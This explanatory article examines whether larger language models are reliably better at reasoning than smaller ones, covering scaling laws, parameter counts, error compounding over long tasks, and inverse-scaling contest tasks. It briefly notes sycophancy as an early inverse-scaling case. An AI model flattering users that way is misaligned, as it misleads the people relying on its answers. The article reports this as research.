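# Whether larger language models are reliably better at reasoning and verification than smaller ones

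## What "larger" and "more capable" mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). One model is larger than another when it has more parameters, the numbers set during training that the network uses to compute its output. Larger models usually score higher on reasoning tests, which consist of multi-step problems such as mathematics, logic puzzles and programming tasks. Developers also use language models for verification, which means judging whether a proposed solution is correct. It is harder to tell whether the larger model is *reliably* better at either task, and much of the difficulty is in defining "larger" and "better".

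### Size, and what tends to come with it

Training starts with random parameters. The network predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Parameter count measures how much room the network has to store what it learns. It is separate from training data, which developers count in tokens, and from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run.

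*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. By this formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and training a model with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 5.0 × 10²³. The second model is four times as large but takes roughly the same compute to train.

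Capability also depends on post-training and test-time compute. Post-training is the training that follows next-token pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Reasoning models are so called because post-training teaches them to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it increases with longer reasoning or more sampled answers. A small model can receive a lot of both, and can also learn from a larger model's outputs (distillation), so it may beat a larger model for reasons unrelated to its size.

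Parameter count can mean a model's total parameters or its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. The two counts are equal in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but differ in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Many of its layers' parameters sit in parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router selects six of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that computation per token depends on the active count, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total.

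Nobody has settled whether total or active parameter count is the better measure of a mixture-of-experts model's size for reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared two such models with dense models of the same family, using probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal state) trained to pick out truth. Both behaved like dense models somewhat smaller than their total count and well above their active count. This evidence covers only two models and one measure, which is not a reasoning test.

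The way parameters are counted also varies. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters for its model under Nvidia's convention, which excludes the table that turns input tokens into numbers, and 3.75 billion with the table included. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token while it processes a prompt and 16 billion while it generates text, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 196 billion parameters of lookup memory in addition to its headline 552 billion. "Larger" on its own normally refers to the total parameter count, and small differences in that total mean little.

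### The scaling law

The case for size rests on a regularity in prediction loss. Loss is the penalty a model incurs for its predictions: the less probability it gave to the token that really came next, the higher the penalty, averaged over a large body of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters:

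L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. They found a similar law for data, with an exponent of 0.095. A power law means that each doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion, and here the proportion is small: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by 0.84. To halve the loss through size alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large, if the curve held that far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such laws are local empirical fits whose slopes differ between settings.

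Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field largely followed that advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these models were too big for their data. They trained over 400 models and fitted a loss with three parts:

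L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by limited training. More parameters shrink only the middle term, so extra size helps very little once the last term dominates. The fit implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how much each training step changes the parameters) for all run lengths, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be.

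Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with the two models from the arithmetic above. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used the same compute budget as Gopher and beat it across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. So by 2022 there was a clear case of a smaller model doing better because it was trained on more data.

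Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use now train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Why lower loss does not guarantee a higher score

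Loss averages prediction error over all the tokens in many kinds of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with whether a proof is valid. A reasoning test usually counts correct final answers. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting news articles and code comments, and still make the same mistake in an algebra problem.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see how often loss predicts scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse as loss fell (inverse scaling), rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

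This 39% measures how predictable the gains are, not how often larger models win, because larger models still end up ahead on tasks where scores jump suddenly or climb noisily. The patterns also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as models grew in one set of experiments but improved steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The largest models in the second set had only a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

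*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more favourable result from 2025, in which pretraining loss tracked capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), provided the pretraining data stayed the same. DeepSeek's own figures fit that condition, since lower loss did not consistently go with better reasoning scores when the data changed. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek trained on a revised corpus, had lower loss than V4-Pro on all of the company's private test collections. Yet before post-training it scored lower than V4-Pro on the MATH benchmark (61.1 against 64.5) and on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages (80.2 against 84.4). It scored slightly higher on GSM8K, the English counterpart (93.0 against 92.6).

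### Three meanings of "reliably better"

People who call larger models reliably better may mean that these models score higher on average, on every kind of task, or on nearly every item in every run. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true while the other two are false.

A larger model can be better on average without being better on every test, as DeepSeek's V4 pair shows. V4-Pro has more than five times the total parameters of V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. DeepSeek ran 16 text benchmarks on both models before post-training. V4-Pro led on 14, tied on one (DeepSeek counts a gap of 0.3 or less as a tie), and trailed on MGSM, 84.4 to 85.7. The size of its lead varied widely. It scored 55.2 against 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, but led by only 0.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Much of its advantage was in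 factual knowledge, which an average over all 16 benchmarks would not show.

Single items need a closer look. Suppose a larger model solves 80 of 100 problems and a smaller one solves 70. The totals are compatible with many patterns, and this is one:

| | Smaller model right | Smaller model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger model right** | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| **Larger model wrong** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
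| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The larger model scores ten points higher and solves 18 problems that the smaller one gets wrong. But the smaller model solves 8 of the 20 problems (40%) that the larger one gets wrong.

Even the claim about the average is less certain here than a ten-point lead suggests. The two models' results differ on 26 problems, with one model ahead on 18 and the other on 8. If the models were equally good and each difference were equally likely to favor either one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7.5% of the time.

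Those 8 problems may not show any real weakness in the larger model. Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose the larger model had an 80% chance of solving each of the 100 problems and the smaller one a 70% chance, independently. The larger model would be better on every problem, but a single run of each would still leave about 14 problems (100 × 0.7 × 0.2) that only the smaller model solved. To tell a real reversal from luck, researchers have to run both models many times on the same problem and compare their success rates.

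Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, did this for BERT, an early family of language models, on sentence-classification tasks. They trained each size ten times from scratch and fine-tuned each resulting model five times. Two mid-sized models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of items, although their overall accuracies were only 0.1 points apart. After correcting for this noise, they found that the largest BERT was still worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of items, depending on the task. The models are old and the tasks don't test reasoning, but the same method can be used to compare current models on reasoning, and few such comparisons are nearly as rigorous.

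### Which comparisons say something about size

If two models differ in size and in six other ways, the gap between their scores reflects all seven differences. Published comparisons range from fairly good to nearly useless for isolating the effect of size, and the table lists the most informative first.

| Comparison | What changes besides size | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, same recipe | Training compute, if both see the same tokens | A claim about size, for that recipe |
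| Same family, different recipes | Data, post-training, sometimes distillation | A claim about size only if the recipe differences are small or measured |
| Different families | Nearly everything, including architecture and data | A claim about the two models |
| Commercial price tiers, sizes undisclosed | Unknown, and possibly size itself | A claim about the two products |

The comparisons in the top row don't completely isolate size either. A larger model uses more compute if it trains on the same number of tokens, so keeping compute fixed means training it on fewer. Gopher and Chinchilla were compared at fixed compute, and Chinchilla, the smaller model, performed better. The BERT experiments compared models of different sizes under a common recipe. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash, but DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the corpus, so that comparison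 belongs in the second row.

### The sizes that developers do not publish

As of late 2026, whether a model's size is public depends mostly on whether its weights are. Developers that release weights, such as DeepSeek, generally publish the parameter counts, which anyone with the files could calculate anyway. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for Moonshot AI's model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion total and 55 billion active, according to the machine-learning researcher Raschka, and Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion total and 41 billion active, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that the closed frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not disclose the sizes of their flagship models.

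A published parameter count also doesn't show how a model was trained. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26 despite their open weights, compared with 95 for IBM. For many open models, readers know the exact size but can only guess whether two models in the same family had the same training.

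A model's price is a poor guide to its parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that inferring a model's size from the cost of running it carries at least a twofold uncertainty, because hardware and serving software also affect the cost. The paper proposes using factual recall instead. Storing facts takes parameters, so a model that knows more obscure facts must have at least a certain size. Even calibrated on 93 open models, this method has a 90% interval of about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 600 billion parameters means somewhere between 200 billion and 1.8 trillion.

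It is easier to tell which of two models is larger than to tell how large either one is. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measured how much well-known text a model can reproduce from memory, which gives a lower bound on its parameter count and a way to rank models by size. Applied to closed models, the method produced rankings that matched the developers' own product tiers. So when a company's expensive model beats its cheaper one on a reasoning test, it is reasonable to suppose that the expensive model is larger. But we can only guess how much larger it is, and how much of its advantage comes from size rather than from post-training or more test-time compute.

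## How size affects multi-step reasoning

A model can make a mistake at any step of a multi-step problem, and one mistake is often enough to make the final answer wrong. Small differences in accuracy per step therefore become large differences in accuracy on long problems, and this accounts for much of the advantage of larger models in reasoning.

### Compounding error

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

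P(success) = p^n

Setting this to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the term "horizon length" for H, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. If the model gets each step right with probability p, H is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 138 steps at p = 0.995. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A researcher would need a couple of thousand single-step trials per model to tell these two accuracies apart with any confidence, but the difference is obvious on a 100-step task, where the less accurate model succeeds 37% of the time and the other 61%.

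Yann LeCun used this formula in a 2023 debate to argue that autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it, are doomed to fail on long outputs, because any p below 1 eventually drives the chance of success towards zero. Sinha and colleagues point out that, under the same formula, small gains in p are very valuable once p is high.

Both readings depend on steps being independent and equally risky, and real reasoning departs from this in both directions. Some departures make long outputs safer than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of "key" tokens carries most of the risk, and replaces the formula with

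P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. What matters then is how fast k grows with length. If e_key is 2% and other errors are negligible, a text with 10 key tokens comes out right 82% of the time. A text ten times as long comes out right 13% of the time if it has ten times as many key tokens, but 67% of the time if it has only twice as many. Models also correct themselves partway through an answer, which the simple formula rules out.

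Early mistakes can make long tasks harder. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a theory in which an output can tolerate a fixed amount of total error, so every early mistake leaves less room for later ones. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common kind was the cascade error, in which the model handles the current request properly but starts from a wrong result it produced earlier.

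### Problems of adjustable length

To see how size changes the rate at which success falls, researchers need problems that they can lengthen without changing anything else. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, used four such tasks:

- **Addition:** sum n integers between 0 and 100.
- **Brackets:** decide whether a string of n brackets of three types is properly nested.
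- **Parity:** decide whether a string of n binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones.
- **Index:** return the number at a given position in a list of n numbers.

Laber and colleagues ran five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training existing open models on the output of R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each task, the researchers generated 100 random problems at each of twelve lengths, from 2 items to 500, and gave every model the same problems. They repeated the runs at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). The figures below are for 0.6, the recommended setting.

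At each model size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with length:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p_0 is the success rate on the shortest imaginable problem, and p_∞ is the floor it approaches as problems get longer. The decay scale ν is the number of items over which the gap between the success rate and the floor shrinks to about 37% of its starting value, so a model with a larger ν can handle longer problems. Laber and colleagues then fitted a power law, with ν proportional to N^β, to measure how the decay scale grows with the parameter count N.

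On addition, the decay scale ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. The exponent β was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. If success starts near 100% and the floor is zero, the smallest model sums 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time (e^(−100/26.4)) and the largest about 76% of the time (e^(−100/363.5)). In the compounding formula, these rates correspond to 96.3% and 99.7% accuracy per number.

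The exponential shape matches what constant, independent errors would produce, but it doesn't prove that the models fail that way. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that a declining curve on long tasks is evidence of how a model will perform in use, but that explaining the decline requires comparing the curve with a prediction based on the model's accuracy on separate short steps. Laber and colleagues did not measure accuracy on separate steps, so the per-number accuracies above only restate the fitted curve.

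The results on the other three tasks support a weaker claim about size. The table gives each task's decay scales from whichever of the study's two statistical models better predicted held-out results.

| Task | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B | Exponent β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) |
| Index | 75 | 202 | 615 | 287 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) |
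| Parity | 25 | 81 | 57 | 42 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) |
| Brackets | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) |

The decay scale rises steadily with model size only on addition. On the index task, the 14-billion-parameter model had about twice the decay scale of the 32-billion one, and the smaller model had the larger decay scale at all three temperatures. On parity and brackets, the intervals include zero, so the data at this temperature are compatible with no growth in the decay scale.

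For these last two tasks, the estimated effect of size depends heavily on the statistical model. One version assumes that all five models share the same floor, and the other lets each have its own. With a shared floor, the exponent for both parity and brackets is 0.69, the same as for addition, but this version fits both tasks badly. On brackets, the larger models levelled off near 50%, the score expected from guessing between two possible answers, while the smaller ones fell towards zero because they often failed to give any answer. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore scores much higher than a 1.5-billion one on 100 brackets, roughly 53% against 2% on the fitted curves, but almost all of that lead comes from finishing with a guess. Laber and colleagues correctly emphasise that every average estimate of β lies between 0 and 1, but taking 0.69 as the general figure would overstate the effect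 of size on half of the tasks.

Laber and colleagues also found no strong evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens to solve a problem of a given length. In correct answers, doubling a problem's length multiplied the number of tokens by between about 1.3 and 1.9, depending on the model and task. For addition problems of middling length, correct answers took the 7-billion-parameter model about 3,300 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model about 9,000. Each token from the larger model also takes about ten times as much computation. The comparison is limited because it covers only the problems that each model solved, and a small model may solve mainly the ones that need little work. Even so, a user who pays for a larger model of this family should expect more correct answers on long addition problems but no saving in tokens.

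### The mixed base models

The five models differ in more than size. DeepSeek built the four smaller ones on Alibaba's Qwen models and the largest on Meta's Llama, which uses a different tokenizer. Laber and colleagues acknowledge the switch as a possible confound. Another difference is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model derives from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version specialised for mathematics, according to *TRACE* (2026).

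The base model can matter more than a moderate difference in size. *UGPhysics* (2025), a benchmark of undergraduate physics problems, tested two models of nearly equal size from the same distilled family. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 33.1% on one set of questions, and the 8-billion Llama version scored 17.7%. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B consistently beat the larger Llama-3.3-70B in overall performance, both before and after distillation from R1. If Llama-based models had the same disadvantage on Laber and colleagues' tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model would lower the exponent, and a series of only Qwen models would show a stronger effect of size.

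Without the Llama model, a line fitted through the logarithms of the four Qwen decay scales on addition gives an exponent of about 0.69, the same as before. Extending the line to 70 billion parameters predicts a decay scale of about 368, close to the Llama model's actual figure of 363. They agree partly because the statistical model pulls each estimate a little towards a common curve, but the change of base model clearly doesn't create the trend on addition.

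The same check gives exponents of about 0.55 for index, 0.19 for parity and 0.16 for brackets, so the ranking of the tasks is unchanged. The mixture can't explain the odd result on index, since the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models are both Qwen. Four points are too few for a precise exponent, and the check doesn't correct for the smallest model's specialised base. If that specialisation helped with arithmetic, the smallest model did better than its size alone would allow, and 0.69 is slightly too low.

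### Carrying out a long plan

A model may fail a long problem because it can't work out what to do or because it makes a mistake carrying out the steps. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution, by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains instructions and a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

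One study tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

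This is unusually direct evidence that size helps with something other than knowledge, because the task needs no facts beyond the prompt and models that were equally good at a single step differed greatly over many steps. Sinha and colleagues considered whether larger models do better simply because they average out random errors across redundant internal circuits. To imitate this, they sampled several answers from Gemma 3 12B at each turn and took the majority answer. Voting helped only slightly, and less than using a larger model.

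In separate tests, models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy began to slip when they had to keep a running total, and fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found a similar weakness in the same four Qwen3 sizes. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the models' ability to maintain a counter far more than their handling of individual steps.

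Formatting errors explain a small part of the size gap. Smaller models broke the answer format more often. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote out the whole sum where only the final number belonged, which counted as an error. Sinha and colleagues report that such failures made up around 10% of answers in most cases, too few to explain the overall pattern. With reasoning switched on and ten words per turn, the horizon still rose consistently with the number of parameters.

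#### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so inherited mistakes can't explain the fall. Either the conversation's growing length was making the model less accurate, as it tends to do, or seeing its own wrong answers earlier in the conversation was.

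To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history must come from length, and any further loss as the proportion of errors rises must come from the errors, because the length stays the same.

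When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 improved steadily with size, and models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell at every size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and their plots suggest that it gets stronger as models grow. They offer the plausible explanation that pretraining teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, that larger models do this better, and that the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

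This finding also undermines the independence assumption, because p falls after each error. A larger model still makes its first error later, but after that its size does not protect it from the next one. Training to reason did protect the Qwen3 models, which in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or because removing earlier reasoning from the conversation weakened the influence of previous turns. In a separate test, cutting old turns from the history helped a model without thinking mode, which supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

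The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in practice. They also read published records of failed AI agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on the GAIA benchmark and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates depend on their own judgement of written failure notes, so they are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

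### Diminishing returns and growing task length

Laber and colleagues conclude that capability grows with diminishing returns. Sinha and colleagues, on a different adding task, report gains from size that do not seem to diminish. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring capability in different units. The addition results can be expressed in both kinds of unit. The table converts the fitted decay scales into three measures, again assuming that success starts at 100% and falls to zero.

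| Parameters | Accuracy on 10 numbers | Accuracy on 100 numbers | Length solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68% | 2% | 18 |
| 7B | 86% | 22% | 46 |
| 14B | 93% | 47% | 91 |
| 32B | 95% | 62% | 147 |
| 70B | 97% | 76% | 252 |

Moving from 32 to 70 billion parameters raises accuracy on sums of ten numbers by just two points, because accuracy can't go above 100%. The same move adds 105 numbers to the length that the model can handle (last column), which is the largest increase in the table. Testing these models only on sums of ten numbers would therefore make progress appear to fade.

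By the formula for H, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the horizon. Suppose each new model halves the error rate of the last, so that accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, then 99.75%, then 99.875%. The gains shrink from half a percentage point to an eighth, while the horizon grows from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could keep doubling while scores on short tests seemed to be levelling off. In the data they cite from early 2025, task lengths doubled about every seven months.

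Laber and colleagues use "diminishing returns" differently, to describe an exponent below 1, which means that each additional parameter adds less to the length of sum a model can handle than the one before. On their curve, every doubling of parameters multiplies that length by the same factor of 1.6, so doubling the length takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. Doubling the parameters also reduces the error rate per number by nearly 40% on this curve, whereas it reduced Kaplan and colleagues' prediction loss by only about 5%.

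Researchers still disagree about how the horizon, the length of task a model can complete, grows with model size. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family, so their claim rests on a trend judged by eye from a few points. Laber and colleagues had five sizes and fitted a curve, but on two of their four tasks the growth was too weak to distinguish from zero. The optimistic reading of the formula depends on error rates continuing to fall by a constant proportion, which the formula does not guarantee. If they level off at some small value, the horizon levels off too.

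### What larger models do differently

Running totals and bracket strings test whether a model can keep going over many steps, but they are of little use for judging how it handles problems where the hard part is finding an approach. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) studies such problems by comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B with each other, on benchmark questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming.

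The larger model had the higher average in both pairs, by 65.8% to 59.4% for Qwen3 and by 66.9% to 59.5% for GPT-OSS. In the GPT-OSS pair, it led by 22 points on a set of chemistry questions but by less than one point on a set of mathematics questions. The smaller model led by 0.3 points on a set of olympiad physics problems, a difference well within random variation.

Lin and Huang ran every model ten times on every question and kept the questions that the larger model solved at least 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one, for example nine times out of ten against three. Such large, stable advantages appeared on only 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS, about 4% of the pool each. Because they filtered only for the larger model's advantages, they did not count the questions where the smaller model had an equally stable lead.

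For each remaining question, Lin and Huang gave Gemini 3 Pro both models' chains of thought and told it that the larger model was correct and the smaller one wrong. They asked it to find the first point where the smaller model failed and to describe two to five advantages of the larger model's reasoning, in at most ten words each. Removing near-duplicates left 1,824 descriptions for Qwen3 and 1,963 for GPT-OSS. They converted these into numerical representations of their meaning, sorted them into six clusters per model family, and had GPT-5.2 name each cluster.

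Several clusters shared a theme that Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning, in which a model works out the conditions that any answer must satisfy, including ones the problem only implies, and uses them to rule out possibilities and check its steps. Suppose a problem asks whether two whole numbers have squares that add up to 2,023. A model could try every candidate up to 44, or it could notice that squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two squares cannot leave a remainder of 3, as 2,023 does. According to Lin and Huang, smaller models rely more on trial and error, while larger ones more often find the constraint. Lin and Huang also found advantages specific to one subject. In programming, Qwen3-32B was better at updating every variable after each operation, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models slip when keeping track of a changing total.

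The evidence for constraint-guided reasoning is observational and does not show that such reasoning causes the larger models' higher scores. Lin and Huang always compared a larger model described as correct with a smaller model described as wrong, so the effects of size and correctness can't be separated. Correct solutions to hard problems probably respect the constraints more than failed ones do, whichever model wrote them. A judge told which solution is correct will also tend to find strengths in it. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to correct and incorrect attempts by a single model. If the same clusters appeared, they would describe successful reasoning at any size.

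Lin and Huang offer the smaller models' mistakes as supporting evidence. When a smaller model failed a question repeatedly, its first error usually fell at the same stage, most often in turning the problem into mathematics or in carrying out the steps. They infer that these failures reflect missing abilities and are not random. But some consistency was likely whatever the cause, because they had selected questions that the smaller model got wrong in at least six of its ten runs, and Gemini 3 Pro located each first error by choosing from only five stages, two of which cover most of the work in any hard problem.

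A causal test would change the reasoning while keeping the model the same. Researchers could give the smaller model a list of the relevant constraints, measure how much of the gap with the larger model closes, and compare that with the effect of an equally long hint of another kind. Sinha and colleagues ran this type of test with rewritten histories, so they could show that earlier errors cause later ones. Constraint-guided reasoning remains a reasonable hypothesis for why larger models do better, but no comparable experiment supports it.

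## Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones on reasoning tests, or about as well, but on some tasks accuracy falls as models grow. Much of the evidence for this effect, known as inverse scaling, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions and produced 11 winners. In nearly all the winning tasks, a model reads a short item with two possible answers, and the answer it gives the higher probability counts as its choice. The organisers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants couldn't use, so that nobody could tune a task to one model family. Hired annotators agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the items they checked.

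McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean trained with more compute, from either more parameters or more data, so their curves don't isolate the effect of parameter count. The contest also doesn't measure how common inverse scaling is, because entrants set out to find tasks that produce it. No entry met the criteria for the top two prizes, largely because entrants didn't show that failure on their tasks would matter much in practice.

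### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the likely reason for the decline. One likely reason is that models repeat memorized text instead of following the prompt. In a task called Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and starts it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", but in nearly every model family, larger models more often chose the proverb's usual ending, "fonder". In Redefine, the prompt sets π equal to 462 and asks for its first digit. In Resisting Correction, the model has to copy a sentence that contains a misspelling. Small models typically copied the misspelling, while larger ones more often corrected it. Post-training to follow instructions made this decline steeper in two model families.

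Larger models may also imitate bad reasoning in their training text. One possible example is the contest's Modus Tollens task, named after a rule of logic. In one item, the premises are that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The question is whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The correct answer is yes, but people often get this inference wrong, and the larger models answered no. The task is weak evidence that logic declines with size, though, because "yes" was the correct answer to every item. A model that always answered yes would score 100%, and small models did score near 100% while large ones scored near 0%. The decline may only reflect a change in the models' default answer. Scores also fell with size on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, and sycophancy was another early case of inverse scaling.

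Some items contain what McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor task, an easier task that a model can do instead of the intended one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions. One item might ask what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered at random, while larger ones picked the wrong option more than half the time because they tended to give the answer that would be right without the "not". In Pattern Match Suppression, the distractor task is to continue a familiar pattern. The prompt asks for a sequence that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly, and the model must add the last symbol to A, B, A, B, A. The intended answer is another A, but most of the larger models always answered B.

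Finally, correct examples can mislead a model. Each item in Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. The prompt first gives ten solved examples, in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one to lose. The last bet breaks this pattern, because David won despite a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and only a 6% chance of winning 5. His expected result was a loss of about 47 dollars, so the decision was wrong. A model that has learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome will call it right. Small models scored near chance, and accuracy dropped below chance at around 10²² operations of training compute.

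On NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs (a task about rounding numbers), the small models were guessing, while the larger ones had learned enough to apply a rule consistently, but it was the wrong rule. Guessing gave better results than a consistent error, but that is little evidence of better reasoning. Resisting Correction is a more convincing case of small models doing better, because they usually did what the prompt asked.

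### Swapped function names in Python

Programming languages allow a similar test with an exact right answer. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) began programs with a line that swaps the names of two built-in Python functions. If the line swaps `len`, which measures length, with `print`, which displays text, the correct code for printing the length of x changes from `print(len(x))` to `len(print(x))`. The researchers built 1,000 such tests from real functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct and incorrect versions.

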